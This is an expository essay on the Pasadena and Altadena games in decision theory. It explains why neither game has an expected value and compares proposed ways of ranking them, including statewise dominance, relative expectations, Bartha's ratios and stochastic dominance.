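# The Altadena game: ranking two gambles that have no expected value

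## The two games and why neither has an expected value

The Altadena and Pasadena games are gambles on repeated tosses of a fair coin, and the Altadena game pays exactly one dollar more in every outcome. If both are free to play, the Altadena game seems the easy choice. But the standard rule of decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, compares gambles by their expected value, and neither game has one. The philosophers Nover and Hájek introduced both games in *Vexing expectations* (2004), as they recall in *Complex Expectations*. Readers sometimes credit the Altadena game to Mark Colyvan, whose Petrograd game adds a dollar to a different gamble. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* attributes the two games separately.

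### Payoffs, probabilities and expectations

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability and a payoff, which is negative if the player loses money. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $4 on tails has an expected value of ½ × $10 − ½ × $4 = $3. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Dollars here stand for units of utility, so each extra dollar is worth the same no matter how many the player already has. Otherwise, one could avoid the puzzle by arguing that extra money matters less as the sums get huge.

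In the St. Petersburg game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. The probability of that outcome is 1/2^n, so each possible outcome adds 1 dollar to the expected value, and the total is infinite. This is awkward, since hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. But an infinite expected value at least ranks the game above any fixed sum of money.

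The Pasadena game mixes wins with losses. Someone tosses a fair coin until the first head. If the head comes on toss n, the payoff is

(−1)^(n−1) · 2^n / n.

The player collects 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and pays 2^n/n dollars when n is even. In the Altadena game, the player ends up one dollar better off for every n.

| First head on toss | Probability | Pasadena payoff | Altadena payoff | Pasadena payoff × probability | Altadena payoff × probability |
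|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 11/3 | 1/3 | 11/24 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −3 | −1/4 | −3/16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 37/5 | 1/5 | 37/160 |

Each row is a state, meaning a complete description of the chance events that fix the payoffs. An endless run of tails has probability zero and contributes nothing. In both games the player comes out ahead two times in three, usually by a few dollars, but the rare outcomes involve much larger sums. If the first head arrives on toss 20, which happens about once in a million plays, the Pasadena player owes more than $52,000.

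### A total that depends on the order of adding

In the Pasadena game the factor 2^n in the payoff cancels against the probability 1/2^n. What remains is the alternating harmonic series:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

Added toss by toss, the running totals are 1, 0.5, 0.833, 0.583, 0.783 and so on, and they converge to ln 2, about 0.693. This limit, about 69 cents, is not the game's expected value.

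Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, write the same terms in another order, with two positive terms for each negative one:

(1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + (1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6) + …

Every term of the original series appears here exactly once, yet the total is 1.5 ln 2, about 1.040. Reordering can't change the sum of a finite list of numbers, but it can change this one because the positive terms alone (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …) add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity. The total therefore depends on how quickly the ordering uses the positive terms relative to the negative ones. Mathematicians call such a series conditionally convergent, meaning that it has a finite sum in one order of its terms and other sums in other orders.

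For regular patterns there is an exact formula, which Riddle, in *Rearranging the Alternating Harmonic Series*, derives. Suppose one adds p positive terms, then n negative terms, then the next p positive terms, and so on (n here counts terms, not tosses). Write H(k) for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. After m rounds the positive terms come to H(2mp) − ½H(mp), because the odd reciprocals are all the reciprocals minus the even ones. The negative terms come to ½H(mn). For large k, H(k) is very close to ln k plus a fixed constant. The constants cancel, so does m, and the sum settles at

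ln 2 + ½ ln(p/n).

| Positive terms per negative terms | Pasadena total | Altadena total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (toss by toss) | 0.693 | 1.693 |
| 2 to 1 | 1.040 | 2.040 |
| 8 to 1 | 1.733 | 2.733 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.347 | 1.347 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 36 | −1.099 | −0.099 |

Irregular patterns reach every other number. In Bernhard Riemann's nineteenth-century method, as Riddle describes it, one picks a target, adds positive terms until the running total just passes it, adds negative terms until the total drops just below it, and repeats. The remaining terms of either sign are always enough to cross the target again, and the overshoots shrink to zero because the terms do. A slightly more careful version of the method can drive the total to plus or minus infinity.

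For this reason, a gamble needs more than a finite sum in one convenient order to have an expectation. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, require the absolute values of the weighted payoffs to have a finite sum. The Pasadena game fails this test because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite. The Altadena game also fails, because its weighted payoffs differ from those of the Pasadena game by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 1 and so cannot make the total finite. Meacham instead requires the weighted payoffs to sum to the same number in every order, which is equivalent for finite totals.

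One could keep such gambles out of decision theory by allowing only finitely many states or by bounding utility. If the house called the game off after ten tosses and then paid nothing, the Pasadena game would have an expected value of about 0.646 and the Altadena game one of about 1.645. A ceiling on utility would also give each game an expected value. Nover and Hájek considered both restrictions and rejected them, but Sprenger and Heesen defend bounded utility as psychologically more realistic. Either restriction would remove the puzzle about this pair, so the rest of the discussion takes the games as described.

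### What the extra dollar does

The Altadena game's extra dollar contributes 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. These terms are all positive and their total is finite, so reordering them doesn't change it. If we sum both games over the states in the same order and the totals are finite, the Altadena total is exactly 1 higher, as in every row of the table above.

However, the Altadena game's lead depends on summing both games in the same order. If the Pasadena game is summed with eight positive terms per negative term, its total is 2.5 ln 2, or about 1.733, while the Altadena game summed toss by toss gives 1.693. The Pasadena game is then ahead by four cents, although it pays a dollar less for every outcome. Using p positive terms for every n negative terms adds ½ ln(p/n) to the Pasadena game's toss-by-toss total. This has to exceed 1 to reverse the ranking, so p/n has to exceed about 7.39,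 and eight is the smallest whole number that works. Other orders would put the Pasadena game ahead by a million dollars.

Expected value theory assigns a number to each gamble separately and then compares the numbers. One might object that both games' terms should be added in the same order, but nothing in the definition of an expectation requires this. In ordinary cases every order gives the same answer, so no such requirement is needed. Here, neither game has an expectation, so the theory has no numbers to compare. On Meacham's formulation, an option is permissible if no available alternative has a higher expectation, so a player may choose either game.

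### Why a missing ranking is worse than a missing price

The lack of an expectation is a problem even for the Pasadena game alone. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) compares it with a sure payoff of 100 and notes that someone who follows expected value may again choose either. That may be tolerable, since few people have a firm opinion about the game's worth for the theory to contradict. Colyvan argued in 2006 that the question of whether to play is ill-posed. Hájek and Nover disputed this in *Perplexing expectations* (2006), but they agreed that the current axioms of decision theory leave the game's value indeterminate, and suggested that further axioms might settle it.

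The choice between the two games is harder to dismiss than the question of what either is worth. The Altadena game is better because it pays more in every state (statewise dominance), and we can see this without pricing either game. Similarly, someone who has no idea what a sealed box contains still knows that the box with a dollar added is a better gift than the box alone. So a defender of expected value cannot say that the question has no answer. It has an obvious answer, which the theory fails to give. Nover and Hájek's complaint that decision theory "goes silent when we want it to speak" is strongest here. The axioms beneath the theory do not require the obvious answer either. Terrence Fine later proved that they permit an agent to value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game.

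### Is one order the right one?

If the correct order were to add the terms toss by toss, the Pasadena game would be worth 0.693 and the Altadena game 1.693, so the Altadena game would rank higher, as it should.

Nover and Hájek argued that no order has this privilege. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, they imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards, one for each possible outcome. Each card carries a conditional promise, such as "if the first head is on toss 1, we pay you $2." Someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The game has not changed, because the cards specify it completely and the promises on them are the same, so its value must be the same too. But a player who adds up the payoffs in the new order will get a different total. The game's value therefore cannot depend on the order of adding.

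The argument shows that the order of the description is irrelevant. It is less clear that it rules out using the order of the tosses, which anyone can still read off the shuffled cards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answering a worry that the St. Petersburg game might take too long to play, replaces the coin with a dart thrown at a line, where half the line stands for the first outcome, a quarter for the second, and so on. If the dart decides the Pasadena payoffs in the same way, every payoff keeps its probability, but no outcome happens before another. One could still insist on starting with the most likely payoff, which reproduces the toss order, but that would need an argument for putting likelier payoffs first, and the fact that coins fall in sequence does not provide one. Sprenger and Heesen agree with Nover and Hájek, and the table Sprenger and Heesen give for the game has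 no first entry, because the $2 payoff sits in the middle, with larger wins continuing to the right and losses to the left.

Lauwers and Vallentyne disagree in part. They hold that some orders of adding are inadmissible when the things being added have a natural structure. Their clearest case involves time. If each day of a person's life has a certain value, one may not count days 2 and 4 while skipping day 3, because nobody can live through days 2 and 4 without living through day 3. That example involves no chance, and the reordering problem can also arise without it. Peterson (2013) showed in *A Generalization of the Pasadena Puzzle* that the same rearrangements affect the total value of an act whose consequences are fully predictable. There is thus a good reason to add the values of days in calendar order, but it carries over poorly to coin tosses. A Pasadena player receives only one payoff,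 and does not pass through the payoff for toss 2 on the way to the payoff for toss 3. Lauwers and Vallentyne do extend their proposal to risky options, treating probabilities and payoffs as the things to be ordered, but this extension needs a justification other than the passage of time.

Nover and Hájek held that decision theory gives no verdict. The philosopher Alan Baker replied in *Putting Expectations In Order* (2007) that it gives too many, because each order of adding yields a verdict and the verdicts conflict. He argued that standard decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and that restricting the order can remove the conflict. He considered only a new gamble, the Alternating St. Petersburg Game, to be a genuine paradox, one that restrictions on the order do not resolve. If the St. Petersburg payoffs alternate in sign, the weighted payoffs are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, so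 the toss-by-toss total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Whether Baker's reply works for the Altadena and Pasadena games depends on the restriction one adds to it. Sensitivity to order alone makes matters worse, because the pairing of 1.733 with 1.693 becomes one of the theory's verdicts rather than a mathematical curiosity. Fixing the toss order for all gambles gives the right ranking, but one again needs a reason to prefer that order. A weaker rule would be enough for this pair. It allows any order that gives finite totals, provided the same order is used for both games. The Altadena game's total is then always exactly 1 higher, and nobody has to say which order is correct. Applying the rule requires matching each state of one game with a state of the other, and once the states are matched, one can compare the two payoffs in each state directly, before adding anything up.

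## Comparing the games state by state: dominance and relative expectations

One option statewise dominates another if it pays at least as much in every state and more in some state of positive probability. The Altadena game more than meets this condition, because it pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game in every state. The dominance argument involves no infinite sum, but it assumes that a single sequence of tosses fixes the payoffs of both games, as in the version of the choice that Meacham considers first.

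When two gambles have finite expectations, the dominant one has the higher expectation, because every state contributes at least as much to its total and some state contributes more. Anyone who maximizes expected value therefore respects dominance without needing a separate rule for it. The Altadena and Pasadena games have no expectations, so ranking them has to rest on dominance alone.

### Colyvan's case for a second rule

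Colyvan accepted this in *No Expectations* (2006). He thought the Pasadena game exposed a limitation of standard decision theory, and argued that dominance reasoning can largely overcome it, since dominance gives correct results in some cases where the standard theory fails. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover describe his position as a "pluralism" about decision rules, in which a rational agent uses both expected value and dominance, and neither rule has to handle every case.

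An agent with only Colyvan's two rules can rank the Altadena game above the Pasadena game but can't rank the Pasadena game against not playing. Not playing pays 0 in every state. The Pasadena game pays more than that if the first head comes on an odd-numbered toss and less if it comes on an even-numbered one, so neither option dominates the other. The missing ranking fits well with Colyvan's claim that the question of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed, and it isn't a defect if that question has no answer.

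Hájek and Nover replied that the problem is well posed. The player knows every payoff and every probability, so the description of the game is complete, and anyone offered the game has to accept or decline it. "Ill-posed" would have to mean that a complete description of a gamble can fail to settle whether it is worth taking. Colyvan also can't attribute the difficulty to the Pasadena game alone, because he thinks that the same game ranks below the Altadena game. But a complete description doesn't prove that the question has an answer. Further axioms might supply one. Hájek and Nover were also open to many more decision rules than Colyvan's two, and they hoped that later work would unify them.

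### Fine's theorem

The standard axioms from which decision theorists derive the expected value rule do not imply dominance for gambles without expectations, so anyone who wants to use dominance there must add it as a separate principle. Hájek and Nover report a 2008 theorem by Fine that an agent can assign any finite values to the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg games without violating those axioms.

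Fine, to whom Hájek and Nover respond in *Complex Expectations*, worked with preference orderings and their representation by what he calls linear utility. The classical axioms for this come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of 1944. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, states them in a modern form, and in words they are roughly these:

- **Total ordering.** The agent can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons are transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
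- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B exactly when some chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
- **The Archimedean axiom.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent who satisfies all three can assign each gamble a utility so that better gambles get higher numbers and utility is linear, meaning that the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

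Linearity fixes the value of any gamble with finitely many payoffs, because such a gamble is a lottery whose prizes are sure sums of money. Adding a dollar to every payoff raises the value by a dollar, so dominance holds for these gambles. But the Pasadena game has infinitely many payoffs and cannot be built from sure sums in a finite number of steps. Linearity constrains lotteries in which the game is a prize, but leaves the value of the game itself open. For example, an even chance of the Pasadena game or nothing must be worth half as much as the game, whatever the game is worth. The Altadena game is another infinite list of payoffs whose value is open, and no axiom covers the effect of adding a dollar to every payoff in such a list.

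Suppose an agent values the Pasadena game at 10 and the Altadena game at 5. Checking the tosses one at a time doesn't expose the mistake. The Pasadena game offers an even chance of $2 or, after a first tail, the rest of the game. For the whole to be worth 10, the rest must be worth 18, since ½ × 2 + ½ × 18 = 10. In the Altadena game the first payoff is $3, so the rest must be worth 7. The agent therefore counts the extra dollar on the first toss correctly, but values the rest of the Altadena game at 11 less than the rest of the Pasadena game. After ten tails, the same calculation gives a gap of 6,143. By then the agent has counted the extra dollar correctly ten times, and the whole error is in the value given to the remaining tosses. Because there is no last toss, the agent can keep deferring the error without ever breaking an axiom.

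The theorem shows that a coherent agent can put a price on these games, which may reassure anyone who doubted it. Hájek and Nover instead argued that the result, "far from resolving the Pasadena paradox," is a reductio of the standard theory, meaning that a theory with such a consequence must be wrong. They called for new axioms.

Fine's theorem implies something worse than a missing ranking. An agent can swap an Altadena ticket for a Pasadena ticket, end up a dollar poorer however the coin falls, and still satisfy every axiom.

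Dominance can't simply be added to the list, because it conflicts with the Archimedean axiom when payoffs have no upper limit. The first step in showing this is a 2006 argument by Hájek and Nover, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A St. Petersburg game that the house stops after ten tosses has an expected value of $10, and one stopped after a million tosses has an expected value of $1 million. The full game dominates every such shortened version, so it is better than any sure sum. Then even a tiny chance of playing it, with nothing otherwise, is better than a sure dollar, while a zero chance is worse. No lottery between the full game and nothing is exactly as good as the dollar, although the Archimedean axiom requires one. Goodsell therefore drops that axiom and keeps a form of dominance.

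### Adding up the differences

Dominance can't rank one game above another if the otherwise better game pays less in even a single state. Consider a variant of the Altadena game that pays 20 cents less than the Pasadena game if the first toss is heads, and a dollar more otherwise. This variant doesn't dominate the Pasadena game, but switching to it gives the player an even chance of gaining a dollar or losing 20 cents, which is plainly a good trade.

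Colyvan's relative expectation theory, which he published in 2008, covers both cases. Instead of computing an expectation for each game and comparing the two, the agent takes the difference between the payoffs in each state, weights it by the probability of the state, and adds up the results:

RE(A, B) = Σ P(s) · (A(s) − B(s)).

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and A(s) and B(s) are the payoffs of the two options in that state. The agent should choose A over B if the relative expectation is positive. As with an ordinary expectation, the sum must be the same regardless of the order in which its terms are added.

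| First head on toss | Probability | Altadena minus Pasadena | Variant minus Pasadena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or later | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative expectation | | 1 | 0.40 |

For the Altadena game, the sum is the contribution of the extra dollar, which is 1 in any order. The large payoffs that make the Pasadena sum depend on the order of its terms appear in both games, so they cancel when one game is subtracted from the other. Only one series is left to sum, so the Pasadena game can't be made to look better by summing the two games in different orders. For the variant, the sum is ½ × (−0.20) + ½ × 1 = −0.10 + 0.50 = 0.40, so the variant is also better than the Pasadena game, though by less than the Altadena game is.

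The theory weights each difference in payoff by its probability, much as expected value weights each payoff. If the variant paid a full dollar less than the Pasadena game on a first-toss head, its relative expectation would be 0 and the two games would tie. With any larger penalty, the Pasadena game would rank higher. When both options have finite expectations, the relative expectation is the difference between them, so the theory ranks the options as expected value does.

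Colyvan's original example compared the St. Petersburg game with his Petrograd game, which pays a dollar more in every state. Both have infinite expected value, so the standard rule ranks them equally, but the relative expectation of the Petrograd game over the St. Petersburg game is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a Petrogradskij game, which is the same as the Petrograd game except that it pays a dollar less than the St. Petersburg game if the first head comes on toss 100. Because of that one state, which has a probability of 1/2^100, the Petrogradskij game doesn't dominate the St. Petersburg game, but its relative expectation is still 1 − 1/2^99.

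Relative expectations also remove much of the freedom that Fine's theorem left in pricing these games. An agent who follows the theory may still price the Pasadena game at 10, or at −10, but must then price the Altadena game at 11 or −9, and the 20-cent variant at 10.40 or −9.60. The Pasadena price likewise determines the price of any game whose payoffs stay within some fixed distance of the Pasadena payoffs, because the weighted differences then have a finite total. Meacham sees the theory as faithful to the motivation of the standard theory, because it still compares options by their expectations and only changes when the subtraction takes place. Goodsell has since derived it from symmetry principles.

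### Where relative expectations give no ranking

The theory doesn't settle the question that divided Colyvan from Hájek and Nover. Not playing pays $0, so the difference between the Pasadena game and not playing is the Pasadena payoff itself, and the sum again depends on the order in which the terms are added. The same is true of any other fixed amount. Subtracting $50 from every payoff lowers the total by $50 in each order, but different orders still give different totals. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether any price for the game, high or low, is worth paying.

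Meacham considers this a mild worry, because it isn't obvious what the right answer is. That seems fair for the choice between playing and not playing. The worry would be stronger if another principle gave a well-motivated answer, and Meacham thinks one does.

Peterson gives a harder case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows him. Two games both pay the St. Petersburg prizes, and each also offers a free ticket to a further St. Petersburg game. The player gets the ticket in the Leningradskij game if the first head comes on toss 2, and in the Leningrad game if it comes on toss 3. The Leningradskij game is clearly better, since it gives a 1/4 chance of the ticket rather than 1/8. But if the ticket has infinite value, the difference between the games' payoffs is plus infinity in one state and minus infinity in another, and the two have no sum. Relative expectation theory therefore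 cannot rank the two games, even though the answer is as obvious as it was for the Altadena game.

The formula also requires that the agent's choice not affect how likely the states are, because it uses one probability for each state. Tosses of a fair coin meet this condition, but Meacham describes a pair of bets that do not. Smith is about to toss a coin, and the agent can bet $1 or $2 on tails at even odds. If the agent bets $1, Smith tosses a fair coin. If the agent bets $2, Smith hears of it and, as a friend, tosses a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails. The $2 bet has an expected value of about 67 cents and the $1 bet has an expected value of 0, so the $2 bet is better, as the ordinary rule implies. Relative expectation theory can't compare them, because it has no single probability of tails to put into the formula. It therefore can't replace expected value outright, but a pluralist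 of Colyvan's sort could keep both and use relative expectations only when ordinary expectations are undefined.

### Bartha's ratios

The philosopher Paul Bartha developed a rival approach, which compares options by ratios. Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, starts from the same complaint, that decision theory seems not to apply in cases where the right choice is obvious. (He also shows that some gambles lack even the weaker, long-run kind of expectation that the Pasadena game has.) His relative utilities measure an option x against a second option y and a base point z, which must be no better than either:

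U(x, y; z) = (u(x) − u(z)) / (u(y) − u(z)).

If x is worth 10, y is worth 20 and z is worth 0, the relative utility of x is (10 − 0)/(20 − 0) = 0.5. When the options have no values of their own, the relative utility of x is instead the probability p at which the agent would be indifferent between x for sure and a lottery that gives y with probability p and z otherwise. For ordinary options, this p equals the fraction above.

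The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with the Petrograd game, but the method also applies to the Altadena game. Let the base point be the Pasadena game, and let y be a game that pays $2 more in every state. In each state, an even chance of the Pasadena game or y pays an average of $1 more than the Pasadena game. An agent who is indifferent between this lottery and the Altadena game gives the Altadena game a relative utility of ½, midway between the Pasadena game and y. This comparison doesn't require any of the three games to have an expectation.

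Ratios have an advantage when prizes are infinite. If y is a St. Petersburg ticket and the base point is nothing, a one-in-four chance of the ticket has a relative utility of 1/4 and a one-in-eight chance has 1/8, so the method can capture the kind of difference that relative expectations cannot handle in the Leningrad games. But such a large y hides differences between small amounts. With the same ticket as y, a sure $1 and a sure $2 both have a relative utility of 0, because any positive chance of the ticket is better than either. The encyclopedia notes that on Bartha's theory two lotteries can have the same relative utility although the agent strictly prefers one of them. To detect the Altadena game's extra dollar, an agent therefore has to choose a suitable y, such as the game with two extra dollars.

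The method also seems to require more from the agent than Colyvan's does. The base point must be no better than the other options, so an agent who takes the Pasadena game as the base point has already ranked it no higher than the Altadena game. The lottery then measures how far apart the two games are. Colyvan's formula derives the ranking from the payoffs and probabilities alone.

Colyvan and Hájek (2016), in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, concluded that both theories go some way towards a solution but neither solves all the relevant problems. This is a notable concession from Colyvan, since one of the theories is his own.

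One problem they raised is how to match the states of bets that depend on different events. Suppose one bet pays $5 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $6 if a die lands on an even number. It is unclear which payoff to subtract from which. Meacham reports that Colyvan and Hájek suggested pairing states of equal probability, so that heads goes with even and tails with odd. The coin bet then has a relative expectation of ½ × (5 − 6) + ½ × 0 = −0.50. Meacham replies that each state should cover both events, giving heads and even, heads and odd, tails and even, and tails and odd. The differences are −1, 5, −6 and 0, each with probability 1/4, so the relative expectation is again −0.50. With finite bets, the two methods give the same result. If the Altadena and Pasadena games each have their own coin, pairing states by probability still puts the Altadena game ahead by 1, but listing every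 combination of tosses gives differences that have no definite sum.

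## When the games use different coins: comparing probability distributions

Suppose the Altadena and Pasadena games each have their own fair coin. A state must now specify the results of both coins, such as "first head on toss 1 of the Pasadena coin and on toss 2 of the Altadena coin." That state has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. In it, the Pasadena player wins $2 and the Altadena player loses $1, so the Altadena game no longer dominates the Pasadena game state by state. Across all states, the Pasadena game pays more about 27% of the time.

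Relative expectations, which add up the probability-weighted differences in payoff across states, give no answer either. Consider only the states in which the Altadena coin lands heads on the first toss and pays $3. If the Pasadena coin's first head comes on an even toss n, the Altadena game pays 3 + 2^n/n more, and the state adds slightly more than 1/(2n) to the sum. Together, the even tosses contribute more than 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/12 + …, which is infinite. The odd tosses similarly contribute minus infinity, so the sum has no definite value.

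Meacham finds this implausible, since a player who prefers the Altadena game when both games use the same coin should also prefer it when they use different coins. A second Pasadena game played with the Altadena coin would pay a dollar less than the Altadena game in every state, so it would be worse. It would also offer the same probabilities of the same payoffs as the first Pasadena game, and a player who cares only about money has no reason to prefer one fair coin to another. If the two Pasadena games are equally good, the Altadena game is better than both. This argument relies on stochastic equivalence, the principle that two options with the same probabilities of the same payoffs are equally good.

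### Ranking the games by their probabilities

The related principle of stochastic dominance gives the ranking directly. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it stochastically dominates it, meaning that for every amount it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for at least one amount it is more likely to.

| Chance of ending up with at least | Altadena | Pasadena |
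|---|---|---|
| $7 | 1/24 | 1/96 |
| $3 | 2/3 | 1/24 |
| $2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| −$1 | 11/12 | 2/3 |
| −$3 | 47/48 | 11/12 |

For any amount x, the Altadena game is at least as likely as the Pasadena game to pay x or more, because its chance of paying at least x is the Pasadena game's chance of paying at least x − 1. This is true whether the games use the same coin or different ones.

Russell observes in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* that decision theorists widely accept stochastic dominance, but argues that the usual formulation goes wrong when the values of outcomes don't behave like real numbers, for example when some are infinite. Every payoff in these two games is a finite number, so that objection doesn't apply here.

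Under stochastic dominance, as under statewise dominance, a larger advantage can't make up for a small disadvantage. One earlier variant pays 20 cents less than the Pasadena game if the first toss is heads and a dollar more otherwise. Its chance of paying at least $2 is only 1/6, compared with 2/3 for the Pasadena game, so it doesn't stochastically dominate. Meacham's Difference Minimizing Theory can rank this pair too, because it subtracts payoffs that have the same rank rather than payoffs that occur in the same state.

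Each game's payoffs go from lowest to highest along a line from 0 to 1, and each payoff takes up a length equal to its probability. Neither game has a lowest or highest payoff, but the payoffs can still be put in order.

| Stretch of the line | Width | Pasadena | Altadena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/48 | 1/48 | −32/3 and lower | −29/3 and lower |
| 1/48 to 1/12 | 1/16 | −4 | −3 |
| 1/12 to 1/3 | 1/4 | −2 | −1 |
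| 1/3 to 5/6 | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5/6 to 23/24 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 11/3 |
| 23/24 to 1 | 1/24 | 32/5 and higher | 37/5 and higher |

Write a(x) and p(x) for the Altadena and Pasadena payoffs at position x on the line. The value of the Altadena game over the Pasadena game is the area between the two:

∫₀¹ (a(x) − p(x)) dx.

The difference is 1 at every position, so the area is 1. For the variant, the difference is −0.20 on the stretch of width 1/2 and 1 elsewhere, so the area is 0.40, the same value that relative expectations gave with a single coin. The theory gets its name because lining up payoffs by rank makes the total gap between two gambles as small as possible, which leaves fewer cases where the positive and negative gaps are both infinite.

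The method also handles the two bets with Smith, which relative expectation theory could not compare because the size of the bet affected which coin Smith tossed. The $2 bet loses $2 on the lowest third of the line and wins $2 on the rest, while the $1 bet loses $1 on the lower half and wins $1 on the upper half. Subtracting the $1 bet's payoffs from the $2 bet's gives differences of −1, 3 and 1 dollars on stretches of width 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Weighted by width, these add up to 2/3 of a dollar, the same 67 cents that ordinary expected value gives.

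Meacham objects that Colyvan and Hájek's method of pairing states of equal probability fails if the two coins have slightly different chances of heads, though so small a difference should barely affect the choice. But in these games the effect can be large. If the Altadena coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, long runs of tails become rare enough for the Altadena game to have an ordinary expectation of about $1.69. The Pasadena game still has none, so the area between the two lines is infinite in both directions. The Altadena game also no longer stochastically dominates the Pasadena game, which now has the better chance of a very large win. Meacham's full theory has a further device for infinite areas, which borrows from the long-run approach. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, similarly argues that the slightest bias in one of the coins used for two St. Petersburg games makes an infinite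 difference, so knowing that both coins are approximately fair is not enough to call the games equally good.

### When equal probabilities cause trouble

Stochastic dominance has odd consequences for games like the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2^n dollars if the first head comes on toss n. Suppose the house offers to toss once more for double or nothing. This is a fair bet whatever the prize turns out to be. But a player who accepts in advance has a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on. The original game has the same chances of $4, $8 and every larger prize, but a 1/2 chance of $2 instead of nothing. Stochastic dominance therefore requires the player to refuse the offer.

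Meacham accepts this result. On his view, replacing payoffs with fair double-or-nothing bets makes no difference if there are finitely many replacements, but it can if there are infinitely many. This view has independent support. If you start with a sure dollar and keep replacing the winning payoff with a double-or-nothing bet, the chance of winning anything shrinks towards zero, and after infinitely many replacements you are sure to win nothing. Everyone therefore has to limit the idea that such replacements make no difference.

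*Preference for Equivalent Random Variables* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2009) poses a more serious problem. Goodsell gives a short version with two coins. Someone tosses a nickel until it lands heads, then tosses a dime once. The first gamble, P, is the St. Petersburg game on the nickel and ignores the dime. The second, H, pays double the St. Petersburg prize if the dime lands heads and $2 if it lands tails. The third, T, pays $2 if the dime lands heads and double the St. Petersburg prize if it lands tails.

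| Nickel's first head | P | H (dime heads / tails) | T (dime heads / tails) | Average of H and T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 2 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 3 |
| Toss 2 | 4 | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 5 |
| Toss 3 | 8 | 16 / 2 | 2 / 16 | 9 |
| Toss n | 2^n | 2^(n+1) / 2 | 2 / 2^(n+1) | 2^n + 1 |

All three gambles have a 1/2 chance of $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8, and so on, so stochastic equivalence makes them equally good. But the average of H and T pays a dollar more than P in every state. (This is an average of the payoffs within each state, as if the player held half of each ticket. Tossing a further coin to decide between H and T would simply give the St. Petersburg probabilities again.)

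This is strange, but it isn't yet a contradiction. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane get one by adding a principle they call Coherent Indifference: if two gambles are equally good, then a gamble that pays the difference between their payoffs in each state is exactly as good as nothing. They reason that a person who is indifferent between two gambles sees no value in selling one to get the other.

Since H and P are equally good, H − P is as good as nothing, and the same goes for P − T. These two differences are therefore equally good, so by Coherent Indifference the difference between them is also as good as nothing. But (H − P) − (P − T) is H + T − 2P, which pays $2 in every state, so a sure $2 would be worth nothing.

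### Giving up a principle

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane blamed stochastic equivalence. Lauwers and Vallentyne, in *Decision Theory without Finite Standard Expected Value* (2016), agreed. As Meacham reports, they cited this theorem and a related case suggested by James Joyce, and rejected stochastic dominance along with stochastic equivalence. On their view, two gambles that offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities can differ in value because the payoffs fall in different states. Someone who holds this view can still rank the Altadena game first when both games use the same coin, but needs another principle to rank it first when they use different coins.

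Meacham keeps stochastic equivalence but disputes the inference that H − P and P − T are as good as each other because each is as good as nothing. "Indifferent" can mean that two options have equal value, or only that neither is better. Equal value is transitive, but the weaker relation isn't. H − P combines ever larger gains with ever larger losses, and Meacham's theory gives no definite value to the comparison with nothing. Suppose H paid nothing instead of $2 when the dime lands tails. The new difference would be clearly worse than the old one, but still neither better nor worse than nothing. So two gambles can each be neither better nor worse than nothing while one of them is better than the other.

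The reply removes the contradiction but leaves many gambles unranked. Goodsell shows that one can instead keep the rule that X is at least as good as Y exactly when X − Y is at least as good as nothing, and weaken stochastic equivalence to the claim that, of two gambles with the same probabilities, neither is better. Such gambles may then be incomparable rather than equally good. Both approaches are consistent, so logic alone doesn't settle which to choose.

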